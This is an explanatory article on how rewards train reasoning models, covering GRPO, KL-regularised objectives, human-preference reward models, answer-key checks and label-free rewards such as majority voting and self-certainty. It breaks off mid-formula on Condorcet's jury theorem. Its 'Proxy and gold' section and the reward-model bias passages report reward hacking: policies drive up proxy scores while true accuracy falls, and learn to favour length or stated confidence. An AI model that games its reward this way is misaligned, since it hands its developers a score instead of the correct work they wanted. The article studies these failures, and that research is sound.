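# Label-free rewards and human-preference reward models in the training of reasoning models

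## How rewards train a reasoning model, and who supplies them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many pages of them, before it gives an answer. Developers train one in two main stages. The first, pretraining on a very large body of text, supplies most of the model's knowledge. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward is the only information the training procedure has about how good an attempt was, so the source of the reward largely determines what the model learns.

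Rewards for chat assistants have mostly come from a human-preference reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to score new ones. For mathematics and programming, developers have used answer keys and test suites. More recent work uses label-free rewards, which require no human preferences, human grades or reference answers. Some label-free rewards are based on how often the model's attempts agree or how confident it is in them. Others come from a check that runs outside the model.

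### From scores to updates

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response sampled from that distribution, including both the reasoning and the answer. Because sampling is random, the same prompt yields different rollouts, and training depends on some being better than others. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems automatically, describes the simplest form of the training loop. The procedure picks a question, samples several solutions from the policy, and gives each a reward of 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 if not. It then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the accepted solutions more probable and the rejected ones less probable, and repeats the process with the next question.

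Real runs repeat this loop many times. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI documented one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts for each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Over the run, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since it may reflect a good solution or merely an easy question. The method that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gets around this by comparing each rollout only with the others for the same prompt. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) first set it out, a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ gives rollout $i$ the advantage

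$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ gets a standard deviation of 0.58 and advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, notes that the estimate depends on this convention.) The update raises the probability of the first and last rollouts and lowers that of the middle two. In the simplest version, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the advantage of its whole rollout, so a pointless detour in a correct solution also becomes more probable.

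With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the lone success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success has more influence on training than a common one. If all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whether it solved the problem every time or never. (Implementations keep the standard deviation above a small minimum to avoid dividing by zero.) Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A new kind of score therefore needs no calibration, and only has to separate better rollouts from worse ones within a group.

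### What the updates approach

Raising reward without limit has an odd end point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy which maximises expected reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This happens even when the reward is perfect. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started:

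$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies are: it is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. This objective has an exact solution,

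$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the probability each response had at the start, multiply it by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale. Korbak and his co-authors read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

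The proof starts by substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result this way and traces the formula to statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s. He says researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

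Suppose correct solutions to a problem start with a combined probability of 20%, the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of each correct solution by $e^2$, about 7.4, and after rescaling, the correct solutions have a combined probability of 65%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that rises to more than 99.9%. But a correct solution that starts twice as likely as another stays twice as likely, and an unusual correct method that starts at one in a million ends at about three in a million with $\beta$ at 0.5. *SAGE* (2026), which tries to make models explore more, identifies this as a structural limit, because multiplication favors what the model already tends to do and rare approaches gain only in proportion to their starting probability.

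No laboratory computes $\pi^*$ directly, because nobody can list every possible response. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the policy approaches it by sampling, scoring and updating. Many recipes also depart from the objective. In the *DeepSeek-R1* run, $\beta$ was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the team replaced the starting policy in the formula with the latest one, so the anchor moved with the model. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the KL term to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. The closed form is best taken as describing the direction in which a reward pushes a model. How far the model moves depends on the recipe and on when training stops.

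### One problem, four sources of reward

Neither formula specifies where $r$ comes from. It can come from human comparisons, reference answers, the model's own outputs, or outside checks, and a small problem can show how these sources differ. How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. The six multiples of 15 appear in both counts and must be removed from each, which leaves 33 + 19 − 12 = 40.

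Suppose the policy produces four rollouts. A explains each step and reaches 40. B lays out its work neatly but subtracts the six numbers only once and reaches 46. C subtracts nothing and reaches 52. D reaches 40 in two lines.

When rewards come from human comparisons, people first pick the better response in each of many pairs. A reward model learns to predict their choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to the odds of winning a comparison. The reward model can then score these four rollouts without anyone looking at them. Suppose the scores are 1.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.8. The mean is 0.8, so D, which is correct, gets an advantage of zero, while B, which is wrong but tidy, gets the largest advantage in the group, about +1.03. These numbers are invented, but any reward model trained this way rewards whatever the raters responded to, and raters who did not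 redo the arithmetic responded to something other than correctness.

Scoring is simpler with a reference answer. If the recorded answer is 40, a rule extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with 40, and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. This is the standard case of a verifiable reward, which is a reward from a rule that tests an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the older objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) called it the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining. How widely it can be used depends on the supply of questions with short, checkable answers. DeepSeek-AI used about 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions and left out proofs, because it is hard to determine whether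 a proof is correct. The rule also ignores everything before the final answer, so B would have earned a 1 if a second mistake had cancelled its first.

A self-generated reward replaces the answer key with the model's own outputs or probabilities. The most common version takes a majority vote among the rollouts. Here 40 has two votes, while 46 and 52 have one each, so the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 1, with no human labour. On another draw, though, C and D might both have made B's mistake. Then 46 has three votes, A alone receives 0, and the advantages are −1.73 for the correct rollout and +0.58 for each wrong one. With an answer key, A's advantage would have been +1.73, so the vote discourages the correct rollout as strongly as the key would have encouraged it. Self-certainty, a different self-generated reward, scores how sharply the model favours particular next words as it writes. Zhao,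 Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, put self-certainty into the same group-relative formula and kept the rest of the procedure, including the training settings, unchanged.

An outside check also needs no answer key, and it does not depend on the policy's answers. For this problem, a few lines of code can count the qualifying integers from 1 to 99. The count is 40, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 regardless of how the rollouts voted. Errors can still enter when the problem is translated into code. If a model writes the program and makes B's mistake with "but not by both", the program will run without error and return 46. For problems that are hard to state formally, there may be no program to run.

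He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calling the two label-free sources intrinsic and external. They argue that external sources are more promising in the long run because a compiler, for example, does not become less reliable as the model improves. Real systems do not always fit such categories neatly. Tests that a person wrote for a programming exercise work much like a reference answer, even though a computer runs them. DeepSeek-AI trained a preference reward model to recognise helpful responses, but the 66,000 pairs it learned from were judged by another of the company's models rather than by people.

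### Proxy and gold

In each of these cases, training raises a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the quantity we want. That quantity, here true correctness, is called the gold reward. The two can agree well on the responses a model gives at the start of training and then diverge, because training pushes the model toward high-scoring responses, including some that score highly for the wrong reasons. Exploiting a flaw in the reward in this way, without doing what its designers intended, is called reward hacking.

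When DeepSeek-AI trained with the helpfulness reward model, the reward climbed while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, and used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Self-generated rewards can fail in the same way. He et al. trained a small model on majority votes and found that this reward kept rising after accuracy on competition problems had begun to fall.

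The update rule cannot correct a bad score. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current algorithms rely fully on the reward they receive, and that even PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators graded solutions step by step, contains roughly 20% incorrect annotations. The KL penalty does not fix the proxy reward either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in experiments, explicit penalties increased the proxy reward obtained at a given distance from the starting policy, but not the true reward.

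### What "label-free" leaves to people

Training without labels still depends on people, starting with whoever chooses the prompts. Zhao and colleagues need only "a clear prompt" for their method, but in their main experiments the prompts were the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. The method didn't use the answers, but it still benefited from the work of the people who had written problems that were well posed, reasonably difficult, and answerable.

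People also set the answer format. A majority vote requires a program that can find the final answer in each rollout and decide whether "40", "forty" and "40 integers" are the same answer. This doesn't work for essays, which have no final answer to compare. He and colleagues note that mathematics suits such methods because its answers have a clear form, and that many general tasks lack any suitable criterion for voting.

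The designer also chooses a consistency rule, which determines what kind of agreement earns the reward. The designer may count votes on one wording of the question, require that the answer survive a paraphrase, or reward confidence and ignore agreement. Each choice is a guess about what correct answers have in common, and checking that guess still requires labels. He and colleagues could see accuracy fall behind the proxy only because they had the true answers to the test problems.

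*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a general movement in which people stop judging individual cases and provide fewer parts of the learning process. It adds that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. The seriousness of this problem varies between sources of feedback, which can be compared by the assumptions behind them, how far they scale, and when they mislead. Majority voting relies on separate attempts agreeing on the truth more often than on a shared mistake, while a reward model relies on people's preferences tracking what is right. Scale is limited because raters cost money, answer keys are limited, and a checker can test only what someone has stated formally. A source misleads when the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has stopped.

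## Rewards learned from human comparisons

A human-preference reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and its score replaces their judgement during reinforcement learning. Developers ask for comparisons instead of numerical scores so that raters don't have to agree on what seven out of ten means.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces learning rewards from human comparisons to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which people compared records of an agent acting in its environment. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant.

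### From choices to scores

Developers usually start from a copy of a language model and swap the layer that predicts the next token for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of such numbers into a probability:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

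The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. Equal scores give 50%, and the logistic function $\sigma$ moves the probability towards 0 or 1 as the scores separate. Training lowers the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the rater made.

In the counting problem above, rollout A explained its steps and reached the correct answer of 40, while rollout B was tidy but reached 46. Their invented scores were 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B, and the difference of 0.3 implies a 57% chance that a rater prefers B. If the rater prefers B, the loss is 0.55. If the rater checks the arithmetic and picks A, the loss is 0.85, and the update raises A's score and lowers B's. In that case, the gradient of the loss with respect to each score has size 0.57, the probability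 the model had given to B being preferred.

Human comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores would fit the data equally well, and this constant can vary from one prompt to the next. GRPO removes the constant by subtracting the group mean, but no particular score means "correct". If all four rollouts are wrong, the highest-scoring one still gets a positive advantage. With an answer key, all four would get a reward of 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

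The size of the difference reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other, but not why. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85, whether A is right and B is wrong or both are right and A has better formatting.

### From "preferred" to "correct"

The loss does not measure correctness. Treating a high score as a sign of a correct answer requires several further assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold: that raters can tell which answer is right, that they choose it when they can, that their errors are not biased in the same direction, that a single scale fits all raters, and that the fitted model generalizes to responses it was not trained on.

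Random rater errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose raters pick the correct response 60% of the time and their mistakes are random. With enough data, the fitted reward gap approaches $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41 in favour of the correct response. The ranking is right, and GRPO rescales the gap anyway. If 60% of raters instead prefer a tidy wrong answer, the gap approaches −0.41, and collecting more comparisons only reinforces the wrong ranking.

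**Telling which answer is right.** The usual evidence about raters is how often they agree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% on Anthropic-HH, a well-known set of comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts. People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. That study concerned how assistants use what they remember about a user, which is more a matter of taste than mathematics is.

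Agreement between raters is only an indirect guide to their accuracy. If two raters each pick the right answer with probability $q$ and err independently, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 63% would then mean that $q$ is about 76%, and agreement of 80% would mean about 89%. But high agreement can also come from raters making the same mistake. Raters can disagree widely even when asked directly about correctness. In HelpSteer2-Disagreements, where several people rated each response from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues found that *correctness* ratings spanned at least two points for 42% of responses, almost the same share as for helpfulness (43%).

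The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer correct answers when they can identify them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases a test on the assumption that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, but its own experiment gives some reason to doubt that other people would. The team used nine reward models to train nine versions of a small Llama model, then put the results on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. A reward model's accuracy at predicting human votes predicted the resulting Arena ranking better than its accuracy at picking correct answers did. After the team adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy at predicting votes became a slightly weaker predictor, while the correctness measures did as well as before. Visitors therefore reward style to some extent. This is not necessarily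 a failing, since most preference studies ask people which answer they would rather receive.

The assumption that errors have no shared direction matters most and looks the weakest. The best-documented shared error is a preference for length. Earlier research found that reward scores correlate strongly with the length of the text. In Frick and colleagues' correctness test, a naive baseline that rewards verbosity picked the correct answer only 46% of the time on average, and 31% of the time in programming. On such problems, preferring longer answers does worse than chance, and a policy that optimises for length may learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Replacing people with language models doesn't obviously help. The language-model annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which the paper treats as a sign of reliability, but the agreement could equally come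 from shared habits.

**One scale for all raters.** In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues found opposite preferences for 46% of pairs. A single score combines these preferences by counting each rater equally, however strong their preference. If 60% of raters like A slightly more and 40% like B far more, A gets the higher score. This matters less for a question with one right answer, since raters who disagree about the answer cannot all be right, but it still matters when one rater puts accuracy first and another puts clarity first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that mixing pairs that expressed opposite preferences tended to make the models pick up spurious cues such as text format. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions, found that reward models' scores track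 human ratings much less closely where raters disagree or the responses are of similar quality.

Wang and colleagues address disagreement between raters with a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores. It picked the correct response in 63.8% of pairs on Frick and colleagues' correctness test, compared with 61.4% for a conventional model with the same training data and underlying network. This modest gain suggests that disagreement between raters is not the main obstacle to judging correctness.

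A reward model's performance on examples similar to its training data is weak evidence of how well it will judge other responses. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of reward model from the same 4-billion-parameter language model. One output a score directly, and the other wrote an evaluation first. The direct scorer ranked responses better on held-out examples from the training datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.67 against 0.59. It scored lower on RM-Bench, a benchmark from outside those datasets, with 75.7% against 81.3%.

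How well a reward model trains a policy also depends on the match between the two. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on one starting policy with 17 reward models. Reward models with middling and high benchmark scores gave similar results, provided they came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Where either condition failed, the trained policy did significantly worse, even with some of the top-scoring reward models. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well a reward model picks the best of 16 finished responses. Training is more demanding than selection because the policy keeps changing in response to the reward model's scores.

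### What the scores respond to

If a reward model does not measure correctness directly, researchers can use experiments to find out what it does measure. They usually change one feature of a response, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the score changes.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They used *RewardBench* (2024), in which each test item has a prompt, a response that is better for a verified reason, and a worse one. To each response they added a line such as "Confidence: 9", drawing high values at random from 7 to 10 and low values from 0 to 3. An instruction explained the scale. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response had the low number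 and the worse response had the high one, the models scored the worse response higher far more often than they had without the numbers.

The link between the raters' choices and this bias is indirect. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably generalized from favoring assured wording to a format that was rare in their training data. This generalization error would add to any bias in the raters' original choices.

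How the bias affects a trained policy depends on whether the training prompts ask for confidence scores. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a Llama model that answered directly started with an error of 0.21. Ordinary training with a reward model reduced this to 0.17. The error fell on four of the six test sets, which does not fit well with the paper's summary that such training harms calibration. But when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, the error on CommonsenseQA rose to 0.22, and it ended above its starting value on five of the six test sets.

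They propose two repairs. One gives the reward model extra training on pairs in which a good response should score higher with high confidence and a bad response should score higher with low confidence. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score with the confidence line removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A response one point above average that states 90% confidence gains 0.8, and one a point below average loses 0.8. On CommonsenseQA the first repair brought the error to 0.12 and the second to 0.05. Neither needs correct answers, and that is also their limit, because both rely on the reward model's (or the raters') ranking to decide which responses deserve confidence. If tidy wrong answers rank high, the adjustment rewards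 confidence in them.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found overconfidence in models trained on correctness alone, so human preferences are not its only source. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one includes no penalty for being confident in a wrong answer.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model uses the problem when it scores a solution. They generated several solutions to each mathematics problem and had a reward model choose the best. They then repeated the choice after removing the question, removing half of the solution, or attaching the solution to a different question. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, for one reward model with each policy.

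| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Second half of solution removed | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Wrong question attached | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Without the question, the reward models kept about 80% of the benefit of selection in the Qwen case and about 70% in the Llama case. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models assess whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it follows from the problem. The paper's title overstates this somewhat, because a written solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions of its problem, and a reader could often reconstruct the question from it. Attaching the wrong question eliminated the benefit for Llama, and in a separate test on the Qwen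 models, changing the numbers in the question affected scores more than deleting the question did. The models therefore do use the question when they have it. With Qwen, the whole benefit was only 2.1 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. The results still raise a narrower concern that a coherent solution to a slightly misread problem may score nearly as well as a correct one.

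These reward models learned from labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect, not from human preferences. Better labels therefore do not guarantee that a reward model will check the reasoning.

### Preference tasks and correctness tasks

Several benchmarks now allow a direct comparison. Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has a preference part, with 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, and a correctness part. For the correctness part, they sampled 32 responses from one model to each of a set of questions with checkable answers, then drew pairs with one right and one wrong response. Because both responses come from the same model, style is less of a clue to which is right. Lee and colleagues describe RM-Bench as having about 4,000 pairs, which test whether a reward model's scores respond to small differences in content but not to differences in style.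 Most of RewardBench 2 requires picking the one good response out of four, so guessing is right about 25% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' table from September 2026 puts these side by side. A selection:

| Reward model | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 60.6 | 61.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 64.7 | 59.8 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
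| Nemotron Reward, 70B | 64.2 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 78.2 |

Reward models score about as well on correctness as on preference, but the two scores have different upper limits. Each preference label is one visitor's vote, and another visitor might have voted the other way. If visitors agree as often as the raters in the studies above, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match at most 76% to 89% of single votes, so Skywork's 70.6% may be close to the limit. On correctness the limit is 100%, and at 75.1% the model prefers the wrong answer in a quarter of pairs.

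Results by subject also suggest that reward models are best at judging qualities a rater can see at a glance. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results picked the on-topic response 98.4% of the time, but the correct mathematical solution only 77.6% of the time. It picked the response that obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, 66.3% of the time.

General-purpose models, which can solve many of the problems they judge, have since overtaken most specialised ones. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.8% on RM-Bench as a judge, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 91.4%.

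### Grading steps, and solving before judging

One reply to the weakness of preferences is to ask people a different question. The annotators of PRM800K, for example, marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. A process reward model learns to predict those marks, while an outcome reward model learns whether the whole solution reaches the correct answer. Both minimise a loss of the form

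$$-\big[z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $z$ is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and $p$ is the model's output. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, $p$ has an absolute meaning. An output of 0.9 is an estimate that the step or solution has a 90% chance of being correct, and four wrong rollouts can all score low.

Annotators who label steps don't choose between answers, so step labels don't rely on the assumption that raters choose the correct answer when they recognise it. The annotators must still recognise errors, and their labels are expensive. Zhong and colleagues describe later methods that estimate step labels by sampling several continuations from a step and scoring it by the fraction that reach the known answer, so a step scores 0.75 if six of eight do. These methods use reference answers instead of human graders, but the estimates can be wrong because a model can recover from a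 bad step or make a mistake after a good one. Zhong and colleagues also cite evidence that reward models trained on such estimates are worse than language-model judges at finding incorrect steps.

More recent work addresses this by letting the reward model reason. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to classify each prompt first. For a chat question, it writes criteria and applies them to the two responses. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its own solution. In the counting problem, a judge that has already worked out the answer as 40 has a reason to rank A above B, however tidy B is. Chen and colleagues trained the model on examples of such reasoning from stronger models and then with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label in a preference dataset and −1 otherwise. The largest version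 scored 91.8% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench and 74.1% on the code part, compared with previous bests of about 73% and 63%.

Zhang and colleagues then separated reasoning that covers many criteria ("breadth") from reasoning that works through the problem before judging ("depth"). They sorted the items of five benchmarks into preference tasks and correctness tasks. After supervised training, breadth raised accuracy over their baseline by 1.1 points on preference tasks but lowered it by 2.0 on correctness tasks, while depth lowered it by 2.3 on preference and raised it by 0.6 on correctness. Reinforcement learning reduced this trade-off. Depth alone then beat the original baseline on both kinds of task, but breadth alone still fell short on correctness, at 71.5% against 77.7% for depth. A model that used both styles did best, with 72.6% on preference and 78.7% on correctness. Judging preference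 and judging correctness therefore seem to be different skills, although one model can learn both.

Lee and colleagues combined reasoning with a numerical score. A language model writes an evaluation, and a second network reads it and assigns the scores. The language model earns more reward when its evaluation makes the recorded ranking more probable. This system reached 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE correctness, compared with 75.7% and 65.8% for a direct scorer of the same size. On PPE's programming questions, accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 61.6%, which is still not far above chance, and reading a program is a much less reliable way to judge it than running it.

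All of these systems still rely partly on human preference. Chen and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the reward depends on agreement with a preference label. If a rater preferred the tidy response B, a judge that correctly works out 40 and picks A receives −1. Their training data combine general preference pairs with mathematics and code pairs, in which the preferred response is generally the correct one. Zhang and colleagues describe their labels as human, though they also use separate mathematics and code sets. Lee and colleagues mix rankings by people, rankings by other AI models, and mathematics problems. The part of the reward that concerns correctness therefore depends largely on pairs for which the right solution was already known, either from a person's judgment or from an answer key.

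Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that preference labels may contribute little in mathematics. Their direct scorer, trained on the full dataset, got 71.1% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs. The same language model, with no reward training and prompted to evaluate the responses in writing, got 85.0%. Training it on the rankings raised this to 90.9% but lowered its average on PPE correctness from 67.2% to 64.0%. These are single training runs, so the smaller differences may not replicate. The larger gap, between the direct scorer and the prompted model, suggests that much of a reasoning judge's skill at mathematics comes from what the language model could already work out before reward training.

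## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence

If much of a reasoning judge's skill comes from what the language model could already work out, developers can try computing the reward without the judge, from the policy's own outputs. These rewards add no information from outside the model, so any gain has to come from knowledge it already has.

### Computing the scores

If rollout $i$ ends in the answer $a_i$, and $\hat a$ is the most common answer, or pseudo-label, the majority-vote reward is

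$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Despite the name, $\hat a$ needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

Confidence rewards use the probabilities behind each word instead. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of them probability $1/V$. Then

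$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V p_t(j)\big),$$

$$\text{negative token entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_t(j)\log p_t(j),$$

$$\text{sequence probability} = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t).$$

The last of these uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, while the other two use the whole distribution at each position. Dividing by $T$ keeps a long response from scoring lower merely because its probability is a product of more terms.

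Entropy and self-certainty can disagree. With a vocabulary of four words, a model might at one position give one word a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. At a second position, it might give two words 49.99% each and the other two 0.01% each. Entropy is lower at the first position (0.17 against 0.70), so an entropy reward favours it. Self-certainty is higher at the second (3.57 against 2.08) because its formula weights every word equally. It therefore rewards the model for ruling words out, even when the model has not settled on one.

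The differences matter less in training. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, all three confidence rewards lower the policy's entropy, making its outputs more predictable. Majority voting has a similar effect on final answers.

### One problem, eight votes

Suppose the policy attempts the earlier counting problem, whose answer is 40, eight times. The table shows two possible draws.

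| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draw 1:** answer | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46 | 46 | 52 | 33 |
| Majority-vote reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer-key reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Draw 2:** answer | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 40 | 40 | 52 | 33 |
| Majority-vote reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer-key reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

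In both draws the vote splits four, two, one and one, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The update strengthens correct solutions in the first draw but a mistake in the second. With rewards from an answer key, the two correct rollouts in the second draw would have had an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. In that draw, only the rollouts that reached 52 and 33 receive the same reward from the vote as they would have from the key.

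### When agreement is a good sign

Majority voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and five wrong answers have 14% each, the right one wins with enough samples, even though the model is wrong 70% of the time. But if every wrong rollout gives the same wrong answer, a model that is right 45% of the time loses the vote.

Confidence rewards don't require final answers that can be compared, but they need the model to be more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones. This must hold among rollouts for the same prompt, because those are the only ones GRPO compares. A model that is more confident on easy problems than on hard ones may be well calibrated overall, yet its confidence may not separate good attempts at one problem from bad ones.

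Zhao and colleagues found that correct responses on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection, had significantly higher self-certainty than incorrect ones. Their comparison pools different questions, so easy questions could account for part of the gap. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response, where the model states its answer.

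The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If $m$ voters (an odd number) choose between two answers, and each is independently right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_m = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}.$$

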